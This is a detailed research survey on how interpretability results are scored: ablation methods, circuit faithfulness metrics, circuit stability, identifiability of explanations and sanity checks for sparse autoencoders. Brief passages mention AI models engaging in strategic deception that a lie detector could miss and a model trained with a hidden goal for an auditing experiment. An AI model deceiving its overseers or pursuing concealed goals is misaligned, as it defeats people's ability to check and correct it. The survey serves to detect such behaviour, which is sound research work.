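*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply from a researcher at OpenAI, argues that the more ambitious goal is still worth pursuing. It compares the less ambitious approach to fixing a program by printing out a few values at a time and guessing what is wrong, and the more ambitious one to using a debugger and seeing at once that several assumptions were mistaken. Future AI systems will also probably differ a great deal from current ones, and people won't know when a safety method is about to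 stop working unless they understand why it works.

The essay also disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written descriptions of its features, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance remains. No existing method scores above zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now, but there is still plenty of room to measure progress.

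As evidence of progress, the essay cites new circuits with only about six neurons and attention channels for behaviors roughly as complex as the name task, whose circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. The new circuits also remain faithful when everything else is set to its mean over all the training data, a harder test than using means from similar sentences. But they come from models trained from scratch to have few connections. According to the essay, this complicates the comparison, and randomly chosen parts of these models are much harder to interpret than the circuits.

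One commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding is a coherent aim, because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and even a perfect answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter saw little reason not to call the aim pragmatic if it is only to give much more reliable answers than simple methods do. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers could explain a network's behavior separately on many small regions of data without any single explanation covering them all. The digit circuits are a small example of such local explanations, since each covers only three images and their surroundings.

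A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more optimistic about the ambitious project. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and can inspect them completely, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Full access makes experiments easier, but it doesn't guarantee a short explanation, as Gross and colleagues found when they encountered matrices with no visible structure.

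### Useful but wrong, accurate but useless

Someone who had read only the Quora examples might believe that neuron 221 in BERT responds to song titles, and might use it successfully to find questions about songs on Quora. The explanation would still be wrong, and the method would fail on Wikipedia. Google DeepMind similarly warns that, under its own approach, a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly writes that it should lie could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely.

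A success supports an explanation more strongly the less likely it would have been if the explanation were wrong. Suppose testers with a correct explanation find a certain weakness 90% of the time. If testers with a wrong explanation find it 80% of the time because it is easy to spot, a success multiplies the odds that the explanation is correct by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If they find it only 10% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 9. Wang and colleagues concede that their prompts were easy to find, which seriously weakens the support for their explanation, though their control helps by excluding one rival account.

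An accurate explanation can also have no practical use. Yip and colleagues showed how a network's neurons approximate an integral in order to add numbers on a circle, but people can already do that addition without a neural network. Even for a model that people do use, a complete and correct circuit might be less useful for a task than a steering vector that takes a few minutes to make. That would be a reason to spend less effort on circuits for that task, but not evidence that the circuit is wrong.

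Tasks are weakest as a test of completeness, because a task tests only the parts of the mechanism it uses. Lindsey's team succeeded with an understanding of the model that Google DeepMind describes as highly incomplete. The hidden-goal experiment comes closer to a test of understanding, because the organizers know the right answer and can check the investigators' answer against it. But investigators could identify the goal from what the model writes, without learning anything about how its internal parts pursue it.

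## How far the score depends on the way it is measured

Most of the internal scores depend on which replacement values researchers use in ablation, a problem that practical tests avoid. A low score can mean that an explanation leaves out something important or that the replacement values disrupted the parts it includes. A high score is ambiguous too, because some replacements happen to help the model. Researchers disagree about which values to use, and the choice can change which of two circuits scores higher.

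### The case for resampling

In causal scrubbing, Redwood Research replaces activations only with ones from other inputs. It gives three reasons for avoiding zeros and means.

Replacing a part's output with its mean or with zero may give the rest of the model a value unlike any the part normally produces. For example, in networks that add numbers by representing them as points on a circle, the average of all the points is the center, where there are no numbers. Such a value did not occur in training, so the model's response to it may be arbitrary.

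A model's arbitrary response to an ablation can also raise or lower performance for reasons unrelated to the ablated part's role. Redwood gives the example of a model that predicts a quantity and happens to give larger answers when the output of one unimportant module is fixed at its mean. If the model's predictions are already too high on the test data, this ablation increases the error and makes the module look important, but if they are too low, it improves performance.

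Finally, replacing a part's output with a constant removes all its variation, and the model may depend on that variation. Redwood imagines a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout disables M2, M3 takes over and the model performs almost as well. Suppose M2's average output is zero. Zero ablation and mean ablation then have the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over, performance hardly changes, and M2 seems irrelevant. With a resampled activation, M2 appears to be working normally, so M3 stays inactive. The model uses the wrong value from M2 and its performance falls, which shows that the intact model depends on M2.

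Redwood concedes that this example is somewhat unrealistic, but the backup heads in the name circuit behave a little like M3, since they took over when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers.

### The case for a constant

Resampling replaces a part's information about the current input with false information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the harm from false information "spoofing" and proposes to avoid it by replacing the part's output with whichever constant gives the model the lowest loss.

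Let $L(a)$ be the model's average loss when the part outputs $a$ on every input, and let $a^*$ be the best such constant. If resampling draws $a$ at random, independently of the current input, then

$$\mathbb{E}_a[L(a)] \;\ge\; \min_a L(a) = L(a^*),$$

because an average can't be lower than the minimum. Neither the random value nor $a^*$ carries any information about the current input, so missing information can't explain the extra loss under resampling. According to the paper, all of it comes from spoofing.

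Optimal ablation and resampling give different results for the three modules. The best constant for M2 would be close to zero because such a value activates M3, so optimal ablation would show M2 to be nearly dispensable. This is correct if the question is how well the model could perform without M2. Resampling is better in this case for explaining what the intact model does.

### How far the scores move

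Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices affect the scores of published circuits, and covered more of the choices than an earlier comparison had. They list six choices that define an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to ablate whole parts, single edges or complete paths
- which replacement values to use
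- which token positions to ablate
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

Wang and colleagues tested the name circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with means, leaving each head in the circuit intact only at its specified positions. They reported 87% faithfulness. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure.

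| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so ablating edges at the specified positions comes closest to testing their claim. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

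The last row of the table changes only the order of averaging and dividing, not the experiment. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The denominator is tiny for sentences on which the model barely prefers either name, and a few individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

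The score of the circuit for Python documentation also depended on the ablation method. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. The researchers who found the circuit had resampled whole heads, and might have trusted it more or less if they had chosen another test.

A third circuit, from Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Replacing all of the model's activations with their means gave about 33% accuracy. Resampling gave 0%, both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit, in a clear case of spoofing, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit was meant to show where the model recalls the fact, not to include everything the model needs, so the 0% doesn't refute the original work.

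### Different ablations, different true circuits

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer, whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program, to find out which ablation gives the right circuit. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged.

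An earlier study ran three automated discovery methods on this model using resampling but judged them against the circuit for zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit for resampling and made all three search over edges, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the name circuit to include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation over similar sentences if they take that step as given.

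This settles disagreements about information that is constant across the prompts, but not all disagreements. Means and resampled values from the same sentences both preserve that constant information and remove what varies, yet the name circuit's score differed between them.

Zero ablation also has problems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models adapt to less common languages, when everything else was set to zero, one set of heads in a Llama model often kept more accuracy than the proposed circuit. But removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the set scored well because of redundancy, or because the ablation removed other heads that had been interfering.

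### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

If changing the ablation shifted every circuit's score by the same amount, researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores rank circuits correctly. It compared circuits of equal size, so that a larger circuit couldn't score higher just by keeping more of the model.

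They calculated each circuit's faithfulness from the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, including when the model was wrong. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on these held-out prompts.

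They began with published circuits for four tasks and replaced some of each circuit's components, from a single one up to 75%, with components from outside the circuit. They used no discovery method, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. The table shows how often pairs of edited circuits were misranked. The figures in brackets are the average held-out gap between the two circuits in a misranked pair, in percentage points.

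| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

For the greater-than circuits, choosing by the zero-ablation score was slightly worse than chance. However, the held-out measure for this task differed in that it counted whether the circuit named a later year, rather than whether it gave the model's own answer.

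Geng and colleagues then ran four automated discovery methods 30 times each on every task. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps to improve the estimate. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and Edge-SP trains a mask that selects edges. The table shows how often pairs of circuits found by the same method were misranked.

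| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Scoring by logit or probability differences instead of KL divergence hardly changed the overall rate under resampling.

Most misrankings under resampling were small. Among the discovered circuits, the median gap was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues tested each held-out prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so on most of these tasks 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs might change order with different test prompts. The choice of prompts can't explain the results for edited circuits under zero ablation, where the median gap was 14 points.

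### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit keep computing during the test, but some of their inputs now come from replaced activations, so the same circuit runs under different conditions.

Suppose a head in the circuit responds only when its total input exceeds 3. In the intact model, a part outside the circuit always supplies 2, and the circuit supplies another 2 when the head should respond. Zero ablation removes the outside contribution, so the head never responds and the circuit fails. A cruder circuit that doesn't use this head could then score higher. Resampling would preserve a constant contribution like this one, but when the outside signal varies, a value taken from one prompt may disrupt the computation on another.

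To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs, half from the four tasks above and half from small models with known mechanisms. Each pair had a held-out gap of at least 0.5 points, and the scores favored the worse circuit on both sets of prompts. For both circuits in each pair, the researchers then restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough, which typically meant restoring the inputs to a single component.

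The experiment shows that the ranking depends on signals from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that restoring those signals corrects rankings in general. Restoring them changes both scores, 50 attempts give many chances for a reversal, and the researchers ran no matched random controls. It would help to apply the same search to pairs the score ranked correctly and count how many the search reversed.

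The result could also be evidence that the circuits are incomplete. If a circuit works properly only when a certain outside signal is present, perhaps the source of that signal belongs in the circuit. Geng and colleagues suggest that future discovery methods should test this. They offer restoration only as a diagnosis, because a restored signal may also supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

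### A yardstick that also uses resampling

A circuit can't answer held-out prompts unless something replaces the rest of the model, and a more basic objection to the held-out measure is that Geng and colleagues used resampling for this throughout. Resampling may therefore have the lowest misranking rates partly because the held-out measure also uses it. If they had measured held-out answers under zero ablation, the zero-ablation scores might have looked better.

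The ten models with known mechanisms provide a partial answer. On held-out prompts, the known circuits gave the same answers as the models 97% to 100% of the time. Agreement generally fell as edits replaced more of the known circuit, so held-out agreement does detect damage to the real mechanism. In one of these models, zero ablation favored the wrong circuit in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one, and in those cases the two circuits' held-out agreement differed by an average of 61 points.

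Ordinary language models have no known correct circuit to check against. The published circuit for Python documentation matched the model's answer on only 34% of held-out prompts, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits that did slightly better on average. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can also match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their results on the four language-model tasks show that different ways of scoring a circuit disagree, but not which one identifies the mechanism.

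### Circuits that change with the sample of prompts

Discovered circuits also vary with the prompts used to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using indirect object identification, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement tasks. They made 100 new datasets by randomly sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and ran the whole discovery process on each. They then compared every pair of circuits by Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

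Some of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating an edge varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its average. EAP's estimates of these effects varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average. Discovery methods select edges based on their average effects, so a small change in the data can move a borderline edge in or out of the circuit.

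Circuits were more stable with newly generated prompts (average index 0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. Drawing prompts with repeats may also be a harsher test, because it leaves out about 37% of the original prompts each time.

The settings of the discovery method made an even larger difference. On the greater-than task in one of the Llama models, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with 28 and 10 edges that shared only 3 edges. Yet the circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

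Some circuits in the study matched the model too poorly for their instability to matter much. For the name task in the same model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time. The index also counts every edge equally, so it could obscure a stable core of edges if the others vary. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results don't prove that several circuits explain the model equally well, because more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation.

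### What a report has to state

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. To interpret a faithfulness score, a reader needs to know at least:

- which parts and token positions the researcher ablated, and which parts stayed intact without counting as part of the circuit
- what the replacement values were and which prompts they came from
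- the metric, the baseline and the order of averaging, along with the spread across individual prompts
- how random circuits of the same size score
- how much the circuit changes with a new sample of prompts
- how the score changes under another reasonable ablation

Leaving parts of the model intact during a test can raise a circuit's score considerably. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests circuits of MLP neurons while leaving every attention head and all the MLP layers before layer 16 intact. Its 0% baseline, however, ablates all the heads and all the MLP neurons, so an empty circuit could score above 0%. Readers can notice this because the paper describes both conditions. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) points out that Marks and colleagues similarly measure faithfulness with about the first quarter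 of the model's layers left intact. It also reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one of its own circuits, which a reader might otherwise mistake for a success, and explains that the circuit probably lacks many features that work against the behavior.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* sets a useful example by comparing each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a circuit's stability on at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8, which is higher than their own average for EAP-IG.

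Some recent papers check their results under more than one kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of removing fixed sets of heads and of patching them in two directions, without assuming that one circuit will hold for all of these interventions.

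Such checks can also show that a result is robust. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they are to be backups in the name circuit, and measures the chance that a real backup ranks above a head that isn't one. When heads were ablated one at a time, this chance ranged from 0.60 when their outputs were replaced with zeros to 0.75 when they were replaced with means. With the paper's method, which ablates heads in combination, it stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 for zeros, means, resampled values and random noise.

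## Whether incompatible explanations can pass the same test

Two contradictory explanations might both get a perfect score on a test, even if researchers agreed on all of its settings. Passing would then not show which, if either, was true. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a given set of criteria.

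Two different explanations can both be right, as when one summarizes a process and the other describes it in detail. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behavior, simplify the network in the same way, and either name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

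### Two readings of the same neurons

Suppose a small network computes XOR, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is true. It has two hidden neurons, $p$ and $q$, and each is less active when more inputs are true.

| True inputs | Activation of $p$ | Activation of $q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | High | High | 0 |
| One | Medium | Medium | 1 |
| Both | Low | Low | 0 |

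To describe a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher picks a cutoff and counts activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0. With a cutoff between low and medium, a neuron is 1 unless both inputs are true, which makes it a NAND gate. With a cutoff between medium and high, it is 1 only if neither input is true, which makes it a NOR gate. This allows two readings of the network:

- $p$ is NAND and $q$ is NOR, and the output is 1 when $p=1$ and $q=0$.
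- $p$ is NOR and $q$ is NAND, and the output is 1 when $q=1$ and $p=0$.

Both readings give the right answer for every input and fit every activation in the table, but they disagree about what each neuron contributes.

An interchange intervention could distinguish the two readings. Suppose one input is true, and a researcher replaces $p$'s medium activation with the high activation it has when neither is true. On the first reading, $p$ was already 1, so the output should stay at 1. On the second, $p$ changes from 0 to 1, so the output should fall to 0. At least one reading must be wrong, and both could be wrong, since the rest of the network may respond to all three levels of $p$.

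### How many explanations passed

This example simplifies one of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check nearly every candidate explanation. Each had two inputs, two hidden layers of the same size and one output per logic gate. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search began by running every possible sub-network by itself, with everything else deleted, and keeping those that made no mistakes. The next step was to look for every way to label the neurons as logic gates so that each neuron's value followed from the values in the layer before.

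The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each of its intermediate values. A match required an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, meaning that the network and the formula agreed after every swap.

They give detailed results for two XOR networks with three neurons in each hidden layer.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
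| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 | 59 |
| Ways to label the neurons in those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that matched | 2 | 4 |
| Ways to match those formulas to neurons | 159 | 12 |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit counts are underestimates, because in these larger experiments Méloux and colleagues skipped any circuit that kept 70% or more of the network.

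Training the networks for longer did little to reduce the number of explanations. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline leveled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### How many of them really disagree

The totals overstate the number of rival explanations. A circuit counted as valid if it computed XOR, even if it contained unnecessary parts, so a small circuit and a larger one that includes it could both count. A circuit with only one of two redundant routes would also count. It would fail the criterion of completeness under knockouts, but Méloux and colleagues did not apply that criterion.

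Many of the labelings also differ very little. For one circuit in the second network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 ways to label the neurons. These use only six sets of cutoffs, and labelings with the same cutoffs give every neuron the same value on every ordinary input. They differ only on combinations of neuron values that never occur, such as a NAND neuron at 0 while a NOR neuron is at 1, because the first requires both inputs to be true and the second requires both to be false.

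The algorithm-first search left even less disagreement in this network. Two of the four matching formulas were

$$(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". These use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high state stands for a statement or its opposite. The other two formulas add redundant steps. All 12 matches assign "A and B", or its opposite, to the same neuron in the first hidden layer, and "A or B", or its opposite, to one or both of the other two. For this network, then, the interventions came close to picking out a single procedure, although they couldn't say which of two interchangeable neurons carried it out.

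The six sets of cutoffs still include real contradictions, such as the two readings of $p$ and $q$. The first network had 159 matches for only two formulas, and Méloux and colleagues do not list the matches, so it is unclear how many are just relabelings. Their result is strongest against explanations that researchers check only by running a circuit and labeling its parts.

### When the map contains the algorithm

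Interchange interventions are less decisive when the researcher can also choose how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables, as in the version of causal abstraction by Geiger and colleagues. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limits on the translation, which they call an alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof needs five assumptions:

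- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers for the task.

Suppose a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, but a researcher wrongly believes that it adds the last two first. Under the researcher's algorithm, the intermediate sum is 8 on the input [1, 3, 5] and 11 on [4, 5, 6]. If the researcher replaces the 8 in the first run with the 11 from the second, this algorithm predicts an output of 1 + 11, or 12.

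A flexible enough map can make this prediction come true. Since the activation is different for every input, the map can recover the input [1, 3, 5] from it, add 3 and 5, and store the 8 in a new variable. After the researcher changes the 8 to 11, the map converts the result back into an activation for which the network outputs 12. The network passes every such test although it never adds the last two numbers first, because the map does that addition.

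The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. However, the proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding one from limited data could be much harder.

### Matching algorithms to untrained models

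Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They compared maps that use individual neurons, linear maps that can rotate the activation space, and nonlinear maps made from a small reversible neural network. They trained the maps without changing the model.

A small network was trained to classify whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With linear maps, two candidate algorithms matched the trained network well in its early layers but much less well in the third, which seemed to indicate where the network kept its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms matched almost perfectly at every layer, so the fit no longer suggested a location. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

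The second task was indirect object identification, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps gave 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size, though these models couldn't do the task. These models do not meet the proof's fifth assumption.

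For the task with pairs of vectors, a third algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector, failed the test, staying at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small for it.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's performance, while the most complex nonlinear maps scored nearly 100% throughout. This suggests that linear maps mostly reflect what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. There is also evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss a correct explanation that relies on those concepts.

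New inputs provide a better check. The maps had worked on held-out sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test sentences was low. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general procedure. A researcher could therefore reject them without deciding whether the model's concepts are linear.

### What scores well on a random network

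A network with random weights is a useful control for other tests too, because it has no learned mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on a randomized version of the model, and believing a result only if the trained model clearly does better.

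In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of the SAEs' features and judge whether the words marked in a text fit each description.

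In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The SAEs also often reconstructed the two versions' activations similarly well. Heap and colleagues then replaced the input to a trained model with noise, so that a word had a different representation each time it appeared. Interpretability scores fell to about chance, which shows that the test is sensitive to some differences.

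In the randomized models, features seem to track the words themselves. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. In randomized models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature for a single word is easy to describe, and the description can be correct.

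Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network largely preserves the sparse structure of its input. An SAE may describe this structure accurately, so the high scores are not simply false positives, but they don't show whether training produced the structure. Random networks also don't always score well. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

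### Random parts in the dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature wrote in a fixed random direction. In another, fixed random directions determined when features activated. In a third, the directions that features wrote could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

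| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is a weaker control than it sounds, because its features could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, which is very high in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions have similarities close to 0. In the other two versions, half of the SAE could still adapt to the random half. The results show that these scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but they don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

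Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 features.

When some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But one recovered 43% of the true directions, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. So dictionaries with the same reconstruction score can contain very different features. When all directions were equally common, the best SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not show which SAE had found the true directions.

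### Different circuits for rare and common words

Explanations that look different may also describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The researchers used words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixture, and searched for circuits with the discovery method ACDC. Three samples of words for each of these five conditions, run on five Pythia models, gave 75 circuits.

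The model appears to copy rare and common words in the same way, even though the circuits for different frequency ranges had different edges and those for rarer words were larger. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other ranges, the edges found for only one range helped on all of them. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common words without disrupting the copying.

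Whether differences between circuits are visible depends on how the researcher runs them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. For example, if a circuit includes 3 of a head's 200 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 197. Source-level evaluation raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also makes differences between circuits hard to study, because the extra edges can substitute for edges that a circuit lacks.

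The researchers checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms when they existed. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, and the method found differences in both the circuits' edges and what the circuits did.

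The smallest advantage the researchers could reliably detect for a circuit on its own frequency range was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so the negative result does not rule out smaller ones. They also did not look for differences between token positions or between features within a component. Performing well on another range is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since two redundant mechanisms would both perform well there. The shared edges and the activation swaps are better evidence.

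The study is a partial answer to Méloux and colleagues. Repeated runs on the same frequency range also gave different circuits, so non-unique circuits also occur outside toy networks. But most of the variation seems to be in edges the model doesn't need. Researchers can reduce this variation by running the discovery method several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which is more informative than comparing two individual circuits.

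### Adding a criterion

One response to rival explanations is to tighten the test until only one passes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two situations. Sometimes many explanations fit because the data don't narrow them down enough, and limiting the allowed explanations helps, for example by requiring simplicity. In other cases the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behavior, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

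Description length suits the first situation. If an explanation's length includes its alignment map, then a map that adds two numbers itself lengthens the explanation by the bits needed to describe the addition. A complex map for a random network would then look long next to the simple algorithm it supposedly reveals. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations, and some proposed measuring a probe's description length along with its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate over probes never produced an agreed solution.

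Length is less convincing for choosing between circuits. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node, and report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer either reading of $p$ and $q$, since the two are mirror images and equally long.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a stricter criterion. They argue that a network contains a unique explanation of its own behavior in the steps by which it computes an answer. They call an explanation faithful if the intermediate activations it implies closely match the network's at every layer, so matching outputs is not enough.

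This gives researchers a definite target, but an explanation can match activations on ordinary inputs and still miss it, as the cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step did.

### Accepting equivalent explanations

Researchers could instead treat two explanations as the same if they predict the same result for every intervention. The two XOR formulas that differ only in what a high activation stands for would then count as one explanation, but the two readings of $p$ and $q$ would still be distinct, because they predict different outputs when a researcher changes $p$ alone. Méloux and colleagues give a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

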